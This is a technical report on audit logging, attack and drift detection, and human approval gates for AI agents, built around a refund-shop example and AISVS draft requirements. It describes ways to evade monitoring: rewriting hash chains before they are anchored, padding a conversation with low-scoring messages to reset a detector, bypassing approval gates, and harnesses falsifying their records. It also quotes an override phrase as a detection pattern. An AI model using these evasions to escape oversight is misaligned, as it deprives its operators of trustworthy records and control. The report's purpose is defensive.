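An April 2026 snapshot of the AISVS chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, requires audit logs at Level 2 to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. A company can use storage that only accepts additions (append-only or write-once), link the records in a hash chain, or provide "equivalent integrity guarantees that can be independently verified". Level 2 also requires the agent's actions to be signed and timestamped. The March draft of the monitoring chapter, *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, requires log storage at Level 1 to have access controls and backups, and logs to be encrypted in storage and in transit.

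Encryption stops outsiders from reading the log, but anyone with the right credentials can still delete it. Access control limits who has those credentials, but the administrator who manages access can usually grant themselves the credentials. The Level 2 alternatives differ a lot in strength. It is unclear from the wording whether "independently verified" applies to all of them. If it doesn't, a hash chain on the agent's own server seems to satisfy the requirement.

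Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the logging duty in Article 12 of the AI Act does not prescribe cryptographic tamper evidence. Under the wording alone, a provider could comply with a text file that any administrator can edit. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post by a tool developer on a European Commission discussion site, argues that the Act effectively requires records that a stranger can check without trusting the operator. Article 12 contains no such duty, but records of this kind would still be useful, because someone harmed by the system has little reason to accept a record that only the operator can vouch for.

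### How a hash chain works

A hash chain uses the same kind of fingerprint as the input hash in the refund records. Changing a single character of a record gives a completely different fingerprint, and in a chain each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i-1), r(i))

Here H is the hash function that computes the fingerprints, r(i) is the i-th record, h(i) is its fingerprint, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) treat this as the classic design and try to improve on it. The table shows a chain of three records from the refund case after someone changed the amount in the second record from 480 to 48 euros. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

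| Record | Stored fingerprint | Fingerprint recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| r(1): permission check, "allow" | 8f21 | 8f21 |
| r(2): refund request, 480 euros, now edited to 48 | 5d90 | c77e |
| r(3): payment tool, "paid" | e204 | 1b3a |

The verifier starts from h(0) and recomputes each fingerprint in turn. The first matches but the second does not, so the verifier reports a break at r(2). If the editor replaces 5d90 with c77e to hide the change, the break moves to r(3), because the stored e204 depended on 5d90. Deleting r(2) or swapping it with r(3) also breaks the chain.

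### Truncated and recomputed chains

If someone deletes r(3), the remaining two records still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, explains that a cut-off chain looks exactly like a complete but shorter log. The verifier can tell the difference only if it has the latest fingerprint and the number of entries from another source.

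Anyone can compute H, so the editor can also replace both 5d90 and e204 with the recomputed values, and every link will then check out. Adding a secret key to the calculation stops an intruder who can write to the log but does not have the key, though not an administrator who has both write access and the key.

The usual remedy is anchoring, which means regularly sending the latest fingerprint to someone outside the administrator's control. If the shop had sent e204 to its auditor that night, the auditor could have detected the edit because the altered chain ends in 1b3a. Records written since the last anchor can still be altered without detection. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, at one event per second, anchoring every 100 events leaves a window of 100 seconds, and anchoring every 1,000 leaves about 17 minutes.

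The anchor could go to a timestamping authority, a public transparency log or a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a blockchain version, and estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 costs $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They argue that a blockchain is worth using when two organisations in a dispute never agreed on a neutral party. They consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. That seems right for most companies, which can name an auditor in advance.

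They also tested which manipulations each layer detects by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone detected 90% of edits and deletions, missing only those at the last record. The 90% rate is a poor guide to real attacks, because an intruder may well want to change the most recent record. The chain detected no forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of the history and shows each to a different verifier. With anchoring, the system detected every manipulation in the test.

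An anchor can prove that records are missing but cannot restore them, so the company also needs a copy elsewhere. GovTech Singapore's *Logging and Monitoring*, a catalogue of controls for government systems, says to store logs in a different system from the one that produced them, and to keep cloud audit logs in a separate account. Write-once storage adds protection by blocking changes and deletions for a set period. But *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log within the operator's own domain still requires others to trust the operator.

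### Merkle trees

To check one record in a long chain against an anchor, an auditor must process every record between them. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. For four records, the tree contains the fingerprints H(r(1)) to H(r(4)), one fingerprint for each pair, and a single root computed from the two pair fingerprints. The operator anchors only the root. To prove that r(2) is in the log, the operator gives the auditor r(2), the fingerprint of r(1), and the combined fingerprint of r(3) and r(4). The auditor recomputes the root from these and compares it with the anchored one.

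A tree over 80 million events has only 27 levels, so the proof stays small. Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 KB for a randomly chosen event in such a log, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. The operator can also prove that today's log extends yesterday's without altering it, which exposes forks if auditors compare the roots they have received. Crosby and Wallach stress that these proofs reveal tampering only if someone checks them. An operator who knows that nobody will audit a particular root can tamper with the events under it without being detected.

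An operator may have to delete personal data from a log that must otherwise stay unaltered. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate machine, allows this by computing the chain over fingerprints of the content instead of the content itself. The operator can then erase a customer's text and still verify the chain. Whether the remaining fingerprints and metadata count as personal data is a separate legal question.

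### Integrity, authenticity, completeness and truth

People often call a log "tamper-proof" as if that settled whether to believe it. There are at least four separate properties to establish:

| Property | Question | How the refund log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Has anyone changed the record since the software wrote it? | Someone edits 480 euros to 48 |
| Authenticity | Did the stated writer produce the record? | An intruder adds a fake approval in a manager's name |
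| Completeness | Does the log contain every event it should? | The agent issues a refund that the software never records |
| Truth | Did the event happen as the record describes it? | The software records "paid" although the payment failed |

Hash chains and anchors protect the log's integrity. Signatures support authenticity only if an intruder cannot reach the signing key, and a key on the agent's server is easy to reach. None of these methods can show that the log is complete or that its records are true, because they protect only the records that someone chose to write.

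Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a log cannot show that it is complete, even with signatures and anchors. Suppose an agent's log shows two emails, both with valid approval. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent an unapproved email without logging it. The log, its signatures and its anchors would be identical in both cases, so no method that reads only these can establish that every email had approval. Refuting that claim is easier, since one email that demonstrably went out and a complete approval record with no approval for it are enough.

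Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated this on real harnesses, the programs that run an AI agent, carry out its tool calls and write its record. They added a hash chain to the coding assistant aider, then made aider falsify its own records as it ran. Aider left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted an invented sentence in 14 others, and the chain verified in all 28.

Records can also be incomplete without sabotage. The released version of SWE-agent, another coding harness, left material out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, mostly because it rejects replies that contain several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Nothing in the resulting records reveals the gap. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

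### Records written outside the agent

Dai and colleagues propose having a separate process keep a second record. It logs everything that passes between the harness and the model, every program the agent starts and every file it changes. A script then checks this record against the harness's own, and vice versa. With all rules fixed in advance, the script caught 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it did find SWE-agent's dropped calls in 15 of them. In a different set of runs, three AI models read records on their own. The most discriminating of them detected 49% of alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of clean records. The tasks were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so records of longer business processes may be harder to compare.

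Whether an outside record exposes false data also depends on where the record is made. In another experiment, the researchers changed failing test results to passing ones before they reached the model or the log of model traffic, so that log contained the same false results. The log of programs still had the failing exit codes, which exposed all 11 falsifications. Similarly, if the reply from the shop's payment tool were corrupted, a gateway in front of the model would record "paid", and only the payment provider's own records would show that no money moved.

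A gateway helps only if the agent cannot go around it. Dai and colleagues enforced this by confining each run to a network whose only exit was the logging process. The gateway also has to identify the sender. In a constructed example from Zhao, a signed agent log passes verification but lists three emails, while the mail gateway lists four. People may use the same account as the agent, so a person might have sent the fourth email, and the auditor cannot tell whether the agent broke the rules. If agents had separate accounts, the auditor could tell whether the agent sent it.

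If the same company operates the agent and the gateway, it could rewrite both records. The best evidence then comes from a party with no stake in the outcome. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their outside record exactly.

### Tamper tests

An assessor can test the protection on a copy of the log. The right-hand column applies to a log with a hash chain, numbered entries and an outside anchor.

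| The assessor's change | What the verifier should report |
|---|---|
| Edit the amount in one record | A fingerprint mismatch at that record |
| Delete a record from the middle | A gap in the numbering |
| Swap two neighbouring records | A break in the order |
| Delete the last ten anchored records | Fewer entries than the anchor covers |
| Edit a record and recompute all later fingerprints | A mismatch with the anchor |
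| Nothing, as a control | No error |

These checks give the same answer every time, so the assessor doesn't need hundreds of trials. The choice of which records to edit matters more, and it should include the first record, the last one, and one written after the latest anchor, where the system will probably miss the edit. The assessor should also repeat the attempts on a test copy of the live storage, using the agent's account and then an administrator's. Some storage services let a privileged account lift a write-once lock, and the assessor can find out whether this one does only by trying.

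A verifier protects the log only if it is run, so the assessor should ask for the results of past runs and check that a failed run alerts someone. None of these tests detects events that were never logged.

### When logging fails

The log can also lose events because the logging service crashes, the disk fills up or a password expires. The assessor should cause each of these failures while the agent is working and see whether the agent stops, stores its records temporarily, or continues without logging. The April AISVS chapter on agents requires a tool to stop when it exceeds a quota or time limit, but has no such rule for an agent that can no longer write to its log.

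Stopping is safer for payments, but it lets anyone who can crash the logging service shut down the business. Temporary storage avoids this, but it leaves the records on a machine that the agent or an intruder may control. The shop could reasonably block refunds until logging resumes but still let the agent answer questions about its refund policy. The system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built keeps working when its anchoring network is unavailable, but this gives someone longer to rewrite the log unnoticed.

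An outage may leave no trace in the chain. When the logging service restarts, it links the next record to the last one it wrote, so every fingerprint matches even if the agent issued fifty refunds in between. Sequence numbers reveal the gap only if the agent's software assigns them when the agent acts. If the logging service assigns them when it writes, the numbers continue without a break. The assessor should therefore compare the numbers after the restart with the list of test actions. The assessor should do the same after a test under heavy traffic, since an overloaded service may drop entries without stopping. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) makes completeness under real load its central question about audit records, and observes that the literature has concentrated on making logs immutable.

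### Proposals for portable agent records

Several groups want a common format for agent records, so that a customer or court could check a record without the operator's software. In *AIVS*, Stone (2026) proposes a compressed file containing a hash-chained log, a signature, the public key and a small verification program. AIVS is not yet a recognised standard, so a company cannot claim to comply with one by using it. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one expires on 8 March 2027 unless renewed. Stone also co-chairs W3C's *Agentic Integrity Verification Specification Community Group*, which treats version 1.0 of the format as a starting point for discussion. W3C develops web standards, but its community groups' reports are not W3C standards.

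The current draft also has a serious weakness, because its fingerprints leave out the tool's inputs, outputs and errors. They cover only seven fields, including the tool's name, the time and the cost of the call. Stone chose this so that software can shorten outputs and hide passwords without breaking the chain. But someone could change the refund in the earlier example from 480 to 48 euros and the file would still pass verification. The draft could avoid this by including a fingerprint of the inputs and outputs, as aiAuthZ does with content. Signatures are optional, and the public key comes in the same file, so a forger could replace the log, the key and the verification program together. The recipient therefore needs to get the key and the program from somewhere else.

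Another IETF document, the AI Identity Management System draft, is further along because a working group has adopted it. According to Zhao, it says that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident", but it too is unfinished and creates no legal duty. Its minimum fields include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient, so a log could meet the minimum without showing where the agent sent a confidential file.

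## Detecting attacks, anomalies and drift

An intact log lets an investigator reconstruct an attack afterwards. To stop an attack in progress, a company also needs software that examines events as they arrive and a person who acts on the results. *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, the March draft of the AISVS monitoring chapter, has requirements for most of this detection and response process. The levels below come from that draft and may differ in version 1.0.

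### From an event to a response

Take the fake manager's note from the refund example. The shop can stop the refund only if six things happen:

1. The agent's software records the message, or at least its metadata.
2. A detector reads the record and computes a score.
3. The score exceeds a threshold, and the detector creates an alert.
4. The alert reaches an analyst.
5. The analyst opens it and decides whether the attack is real.
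6. The analyst or an automatic rule holds the payment.

At Level 1, the draft requires the system to connect to the company's security information and event management platform, which collects events from many systems in one place. At Level 2, events must include details such as the model identifier and the safety filter's decision, and security teams must receive alerts in real time, though the draft sets no maximum delay. Level 3 adds automatic responses, such as isolating a compromised model or blocking a malicious user.

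The fifth step has no requirement of its own. The closest is a Level 1 requirement for incident response plans that cover AI attacks. A company can satisfy it with a written plan, but an assessor can't tell from the plan whether anyone opens the alerts.

The path can also break at the first step without anyone noticing. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* lists conditions that an agent must meet, including active tracing and the capture of prompt and response content. Agents that don't meet them don't appear in the list of monitored agents, so a dashboard with no alerts may mean that nothing happened or that the agent isn't monitored. An assessor should compare that list with the company's own inventory of running agents. Capturing prompt and response content also conflicts with the AISVS default of logging only metadata, unless the consent exception applies.

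### Known attacks and usage limits

Signature detection, a Level 1 requirement, compares incoming text with stored patterns from past attacks, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and prompt injections such as "ignore your previous instructions". It takes little compute, and an analyst can see exactly which pattern matched. However, it misses attacks with new wording and often misses old attacks in another language or encoding.

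Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude Possible Prompt Injection* is a search rule for phrases common in prompt injection attacks, including "act as" and "you must". These phrases also appear routinely in legitimate instructions and creative writing, so Splunk offers the rule for hunting, where an analyst uses the matches as starting points for an investigation, and not as an automatic alert. A company that connected it to its alert queue anyway would have a good claim to meet the Level 1 requirement, but many of the alerts would be false alarms triggered by harmless text such as role-play.

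Usage thresholds are simpler still. The detector counts tokens per user and per session and alerts when a total passes a limit (Level 2). If an ordinary refund session takes 3,000 tokens, a limit of 50,000 would catch someone who tries hundreds of injections in a row or uses the shop's agent as a free programming assistant. It would miss the fake manager's note, which takes perhaps 200 tokens, and an attacker who spreads the work over many accounts. The draft lets the company choose the limit, so the company could set one too high to be useful, such as 50 million tokens.

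Another Level 2 requirement concerns the ratio of output to input tokens. A very long answer to a short question may mean that someone has got the agent to output a document or customer list, though it may also mean that a customer asked for the full terms and conditions.

### Behavioural baselines

A behavioural detector records what is normal and measures how far current behaviour departs from it, so it needs no list of known attacks. If the refund agent issues an average of 12 refunds an hour, with a standard deviation of 3, an hour with 30 refunds is six standard deviations above the mean. The March draft requires this kind of detection at Level 2 for unusual conversation patterns, excessive retries and systematic probing.

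A hijacked agent can be fast and free of errors, so monitoring performance alone can miss it. AWS warns against this in its guidance on operating agents, because some anomalies appear only in behaviour, such as which tools an agent selects or how often it refers a case to a person.

The baseline can come from the agent's own past or from similar agents. *AEBA* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF with no standing as a standard, uses both. When refunds rise after Christmas, every agent departs from its own past but still behaves like its peers, so comparing it with them avoids a false alarm. If an attacker replaces a component that all the agents share, they may all change together, and only the comparison with the past shows it.

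Neither comparison detects an attack that stays within the normal range, such as a single refund of 480 euros. An attacker can also raise the number of refunds slightly each week, so that a baseline that updates automatically rises too. A Level 2 requirement that companies keep baseline profiles under version control helps reveal this gradual increase, because an assessor can compare today's profile with last year's.

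### Whole conversations

At Level 3, the draft requires detecting attacks in which "no individual turn is overtly malicious in isolation". A customer might ask about the refund policy, then about exceptions, then about what a manager's approval looks like, and finally claim to have that approval. A detector that scores each message separately might give each a 0.3, far below an alert threshold of 0.8.

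One solution is a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t-1) + s(t) - k)

Here s(t) is the score of message t, S(t) is the total so far, and k is an allowance for ordinary messages. With k = 0.1, each message that scores 0.3 adds 0.2 to the total, which reaches 0.8 at the fourth message. A message that scores 0.05 reduces the total by 0.05. An attacker who knows this can send four messages that score 0.05 between every two suspicious ones, and the total returns to zero each time. Other detectors use a language model to judge whether the customer's apparent aim has changed over the conversation. These are harder to evade by adding low-scoring messages, but they are slower and more expensive. An attacker can get around either kind by continuing in a new session, unless the detector links sessions.

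Good scores on popular safety benchmarks are weak evidence that a safeguard can handle such attacks. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) points out that three of them, HarmBench, AILuminate and TrustLLM, are single-turn by design and understate the risk from attackers who keep trying.

### Drift in inputs and accuracy

Drift usually happens without an attacker. AWS distinguishes three kinds and warns that teams that confuse them will fix the wrong problem. For a loan-scoring model, data drift means the applicants change, for example because the bank opens branches in poorer areas. Concept drift means the same kind of applicant now behaves differently, perhaps because higher interest rates have made repayment harder. Performance drift means the model's output gets worse, whatever the reason.

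For data drift, the March draft requires "statistically validated methods appropriate to the data type" at Level 1 but does not name one. A common choice in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides applicants into groups and compares each group's current share, a, with its baseline share, b:

PSI = sum over all groups of (a - b) × ln(a / b)

| Monthly income | Baseline share b | Current share a | a - b | ln(a / b) | Product |
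|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 euros | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 euros | 0.50 | 0.45 | -0.05 | -0.105 | 0.005 |
| Over 4,000 euros | 0.30 | 0.20 | -0.10 | -0.405 | 0.041 |

The products add up to a PSI of 0.13. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major change. A bank that alerts at 0.1 would investigate, and one that alerts at 0.25 would not, yet both could claim to meet the requirement.

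The index is also unreliable for small samples. With ten groups and only 50 applicants in a month, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 0.2. An assessor should therefore ask how many cases each calculation uses.

Concept drift doesn't affect the index if the mix of applicants stays the same. To detect it, the bank has to compare predictions with outcomes, but borrowers may take a year or more to default, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Another Level 1 requirement is to monitor accuracy, precision and recall continuously. The bank can do this only with old results for accepted applicants, and it should say so in its documentation.

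A Level 2 requirement covers changes in data format, which are easier to detect, such as a partner bank starting to send incomes as text instead of numbers. At Level 3, the company must also distinguish gradual, expected drift from sudden, unexplained changes and refer the latter to its security team, since someone may have replaced the model or tampered with its data.

### Rare attacks and false alerts

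A detector can be accurate on both attacks and harmless sessions and still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 sessions a day, 100 of them attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions:

- True alerts: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- False alerts: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts are real attacks (this share is the detector's precision). At five minutes per alert, reviewing one day's alerts takes 841 hours, or about 105 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A team of five can review 480 alerts a day. If they pick alerts at random, they can expect to find four or five of the 95 detected attacks.

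A system can meet the requirement to detect and alert on attacks even if most of its alerts are false. The company could show an assessor a correct alert for nearly every attack, although nobody will read most of those alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

The table compares the original detector with three of the ways a company can reduce the number. The third row assumes that 20,000 sessions a day involve a payment and that these include 80 of the 100 attacks. The last row assumes a second, slower detector that checks only flagged sessions, confirms 90% of the attacks among them and wrongly confirms 2% of the other flagged sessions.

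| Set-up | True alerts | False alerts | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 95 | 9,999 | 841 hours |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 91 hours |
| Check only sessions with a payment | 76 | 199 | 23 hours |
| Add a second detector | 86 | 200 | 24 hours |

The last two reduce the work to what three analysts can handle, but each misses some attacks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions for this reason, and notes that more false alarms may be acceptable when an alarm prompts a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade like the one in the last row, which uses compute-intensive classification only on content that a first check has flagged. The 2% in my example's last row would be hard to achieve, though, because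 the first detector has already removed the easy cases.

### Detection rates in published tests

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) found the same effect in tests of prompt injection detectors. The better of two fine-tuned models ranked attacks above harmless inputs almost perfectly, and 89% of its alerts were correct when one input in ten was an attack. When one input in a thousand was an attack, which the paper describes as a realistic ratio, 7% of its alerts were correct. The other model's share of correct alerts fell from 81% to 4%.

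Hijacked agents seem harder to detect. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector scored a random attacked run above a random unattacked one about 88% of the time. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, 1 alert in 250 would be real. A second detector scored attacked runs above unattacked ones more often, and 24% of its alerts were real at the 2% rate, but it caught 68% of attacks instead of the intended 80%.

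A detector's precision depends as much on the kind of harmless traffic as on the amount. The first detector's precision was 12% when the unattacked runs were all ordinary and 4% when they were all harmless look-alikes. A vendor's precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless cases. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a similar gap in Anthropic's tests of its safeguards against dangerous chemistry advice. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test, but 26% from a set of expert-level ones. A university laboratory and a homework service could therefore get very different numbers of false alerts from the same safeguard. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors.

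Detectors also become less effective as attackers change their methods. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a detector trained only on the first month of data caught 96% to 98% of jailbreaks at fixed low false-alarm rates. Weekly retraining raised this to over 99%, and worked about as well with the detector's own labels as with real ones. Retraining mostly reduces missed attacks, however. In the example above, even a detector that caught all 100 attacks would still produce 9,999 false alerts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

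When a system refers doubtful cases to a person, its detection and false-alarm rates can omit the reviewers' workload. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a defence that can allow a request, deny it or send it to a reviewer. When referrals counted as detections, the defence caught 94.77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 11.70% of harmless requests. When only denials counted, the same run caught 0.80% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.51% of harmless requests. Neither pair of figures includes the share of all traffic sent to a reviewer, which was 68.5%.

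That share would be lower in live use, because attacks must have made up most of the test collection. The two false-positive rates imply that about 10% of harmless requests went to a reviewer. A service that receives a million requests a day would still send about 100,000 of them to reviewers.

### NIST's survey of monitoring practice

A low false-alarm rate makes review possible, but someone still has to be responsible for reviewing the alarms. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found that many organisations have not decided who that is. The report, NIST AI 800-4 from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, documents what practitioners find difficult and sets no requirements.

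The evidence comes from three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, industry and civil society, and a larger one with the NIST AI Consortium had 157 attendees. These add up to 216, although the report also gives a total of over 250. Participants in the large workshop proposed their own categories of monitoring before the organisers showed them a draft. Two reviewers sorted the statements from the workshops, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

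The result was six categories. The examples in the last column are illustrations for the refund agent and do not come from NIST.

| Category | NIST's question, in short | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refunds that staff later reverse |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Failed calls to the payment tool |
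| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Customers who misunderstand a refusal |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Fake approvals in customer messages |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Log entries past their deletion date |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Groups of customers who lose out across many shops |

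Rao and colleagues took notes instead of recording the workshops, and invited the experts to the two smaller ones. The number of comments on a topic therefore shows what the participants were concerned about, and is a poor measure of how often systems fail. The literature review stopped in June 2025, so it misses detection studies from 2026.

Detecting deceptive behaviour is the only barrier the report lists as specific to security. A system that behaves differently when monitored would undermine a behavioural baseline, which would contain only its monitored behaviour. The report puts problems such as incident reporting under challenges common to all categories, so the short list doesn't mean that practitioners consider security nearly solved. One participant did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software vulnerability. Another found it unclear "what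 the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", which is the gap between the fourth and fifth steps of the refund example.

Human factors has a longer list, with five gaps and a barrier:

- little research on how people and AI systems influence each other over time
- limited understanding of what users intend or perceive
- limited understanding of how they interact with the system and change their behaviour
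- little information about who the users are
- usage data that companies collect but hardly analyse
- the burden of collecting feedback from users

Attacks can be hard to detect because a security researcher and a thief may type the same prompt, and the log doesn't show which of them wrote it. Whether a question about medication is abnormal depends on whether the user is a doctor or a child. User feedback could help with both problems, but one participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. A company that estimates its agent's accuracy from survey answers may therefore get a figure that is much too low.

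Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be relatively underexplored. This is plausible. For example, the detection papers measure what the software flags but mostly leave out how a tired analyst handles the alert queue.

Participants raised basic open questions about who should monitor, who has to fix what monitoring finds, how to combine automated and human checks, and how to reduce the burden on users. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" An assessor cannot answer these questions for a whole industry, but can require each company to write down its own answers, with a named recipient for every type of alert and a person with authority to act on it.

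### What a stronger requirement would specify

Existing requirements omit most of the numbers needed to test them. RAND, a US research organisation, lists a control that calls for "automated anomaly detection" and for blocking potentially malicious traffic, but doesn't specify how well either should work. HITRUST, which runs a certification scheme for information security, requires organisations to monitor a model's inputs and outputs for signs of attack at least monthly. This requirement is easy to audit, but a company could meet it and still discover a theft four weeks late.

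A stronger requirement would set four figures:

| Figure | What it measures | What could pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of attacks of each type that produce an alert | A detector that almost never alerts |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless sessions that produce an alert at the same threshold | A detector that flags everything |
| Time to alert | Time from the event until the alert reaches a named person | An alert that arrives after the money has gone |
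| Time to response | Time from the alert's arrival until a person decides and acts | A queue that nobody reads |

The detection and false-alarm rates have to come from the same threshold, or a vendor can quote the best value of each. *PIDS-Bench* excludes settings at which a detector catches fewer than half of attacks, on the grounds that a low false-alarm rate means nothing if the detector barely responds. For the online shop, the requirement might read:

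> The monitoring service must alert on at least 90% of planted attacks of each listed type, while producing no more than 300 alerts a day in live traffic. Each alert must reach the on-call analyst within two minutes. The analyst must record a decision and apply any necessary block within 30 minutes for at least 95% of high-priority alerts.

The limit of 300 alerts suits a team of about three analysts, and the company must revise it if traffic or staffing changes. Nobody knows how many attacks live traffic contains, so the company should also estimate precision for a range of attack rates, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends. The 30-minute limit applies only to high-priority alerts because, as AWS warns, treating every anomaly as equally urgent leads teams to ignore real problems.

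Even these figures can mislead. Participants in NIST's workshops raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target. For example, analysts with a 30-minute limit can meet it by closing alerts unread. The assessor therefore also needs to check whether the analysts' decisions were right, which requires cases with known answers.

### Testing with planted attacks

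An ordinary penetration test includes no harmless cases and may end as soon as an alert appears. A fuller test plants both attacks and harmless look-alikes in realistic traffic and follows each one to the end:

1. The assessor and the company agree on the types of attack, and the company fixes all its thresholds.
2. The assessor writes attacks of each type, including several that develop over a whole conversation. Each has a harmless counterpart, such as a customer who mentions a manager's approval that really exists.
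3. Over two weeks, the assessor sends these sessions from test accounts at irregular times, including nights and weekends. Any payments go to accounts that the company controls.
4. The analysts know that tests take place but not when. One manager has the full list and can intervene before an analyst calls the police or shuts down the service.
5. The assessor traces every planted session through the log, the detector, the alert queue and the analyst's decision.

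The company has to fix its thresholds before testing, because it is easy to choose one afterwards that makes the detector look better than it is. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) chose each detector's threshold on the same harmless examples it used for evaluation. It acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since a company in live operation would have to choose the threshold in advance. The study also compared clean and attacked tool outputs from the same agent tasks. This is a good model for the look-alikes, because a detector that only reacts to an unusual format will flag both versions.

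The results might look like this for 60 planted attacks:

| Stage | Attacks remaining |
|---|---|
| The log contains the session | 60 |
| The detector creates an alert | 57 |
| The alert arrives within two minutes | 55 |
| An analyst opens it within 30 minutes | 33 |
| The analyst recognises the attack | 28 |
| The response stops the payment | 24 |

The detector caught 57 of the 60 attacks (95%), but the company stopped only 24 (40%). A better detector could catch at most three more. Most of the failures happened after an alert arrived and before anyone opened it, so the company should first reduce the number of alerts or add analysts. Sixty attacks are enough to find this weak point, but too few to estimate the detection rate for each type of attack precisely.

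The assessor should treat the look-alikes the same way. If 15 of 60 produced alerts and analysts blocked 4 of those customers, the test has revealed harm that a detection rate does not measure. The 25% false-alarm rate on look-alikes is a poor guide to ordinary traffic. To estimate the rate there, the assessor should count all alerts during the two weeks and have someone check a random sample.

The assessor has to test drift detection separately, on a copy of the system. The assessor feeds the loan-scoring model the altered mix of applicants from the PSI example and checks whether the alert appears at the company's chosen threshold. In a second run, the mix stays the same but the recorded repayments get worse, which only a concept-drift detector should flag. The assessor then swaps in a different model without notice to see whether the alert reaches the security team. After all these tests,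 the company has to remove the planted sessions from its baselines, or its detectors will treat the assessor's attacks as normal behaviour.

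## Human approval before an action takes effect

An approval gate blocks a consequential action until an authorised person approves it, whereas a detector lets the action go ahead unless someone intervenes in time. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval during operation. The AI Act imposes no general duty to use approval gates. Its closest provision is the two-person check of biometric matches in Article 14.

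### From proposal to execution

Suppose the online shop also has a purchasing agent that pays suppliers. A payment passes through the gate in six steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as paying an invoice.
2. The software around the model classifies the action and decides whether it needs approval.
3. If it does, the software holds the action.
4. The software shows the action to an authorised person.
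5. It checks who replied, what they approved and whether the approval is still valid.
6. It executes the action, or refuses and logs the reason.

The model takes part only in the first step. A line in the system prompt that tells the agent to ask before paying is not a gate, because the model may ignore it and a prompt injection may override it. Asking for approval in the agent's own chat is not much better. In a red-team study that Kodathala and colleagues describe, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both times the person who confirmed was the one who had requested the reset, not the agent's owner.

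The April draft of the AISVS chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, requires at Level 2 that application logic or a policy engine make all access decisions. Model output such as "the user is allowed to do this" must not be able to override them. OWASP also has an early-stage standard for autonomous penetration testing, whose first tier of requirements includes enforcing the list of allowed actions outside the model.

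Only the gate should hold the payment credentials, because an agent with its own credentials can bypass the gate and pay the supplier directly. An assessor should therefore start by trying to make a payment from the agent's account without going through the gate.

### The AISVS requirements for high-impact actions

The April draft has six requirements for privileged or irreversible actions. The failures in the last column are illustrations for the purchasing agent.

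| Draft number | Level | What the gate must do | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2.1 | 1 | Block the action until it has received and verified an explicit human approval | The agent pays before anyone has answered |
| 9.2.2 | 2 | Display the complete parameters in a standard form, without shortening or changing them | The manager doesn't see the end of the account number |
| 9.2.3 | 2 | Cryptographically bind the approval to the exact parameters, the requester's identity and the execution context | The manager approves 1,200 euros and the shop pays 12,000 |
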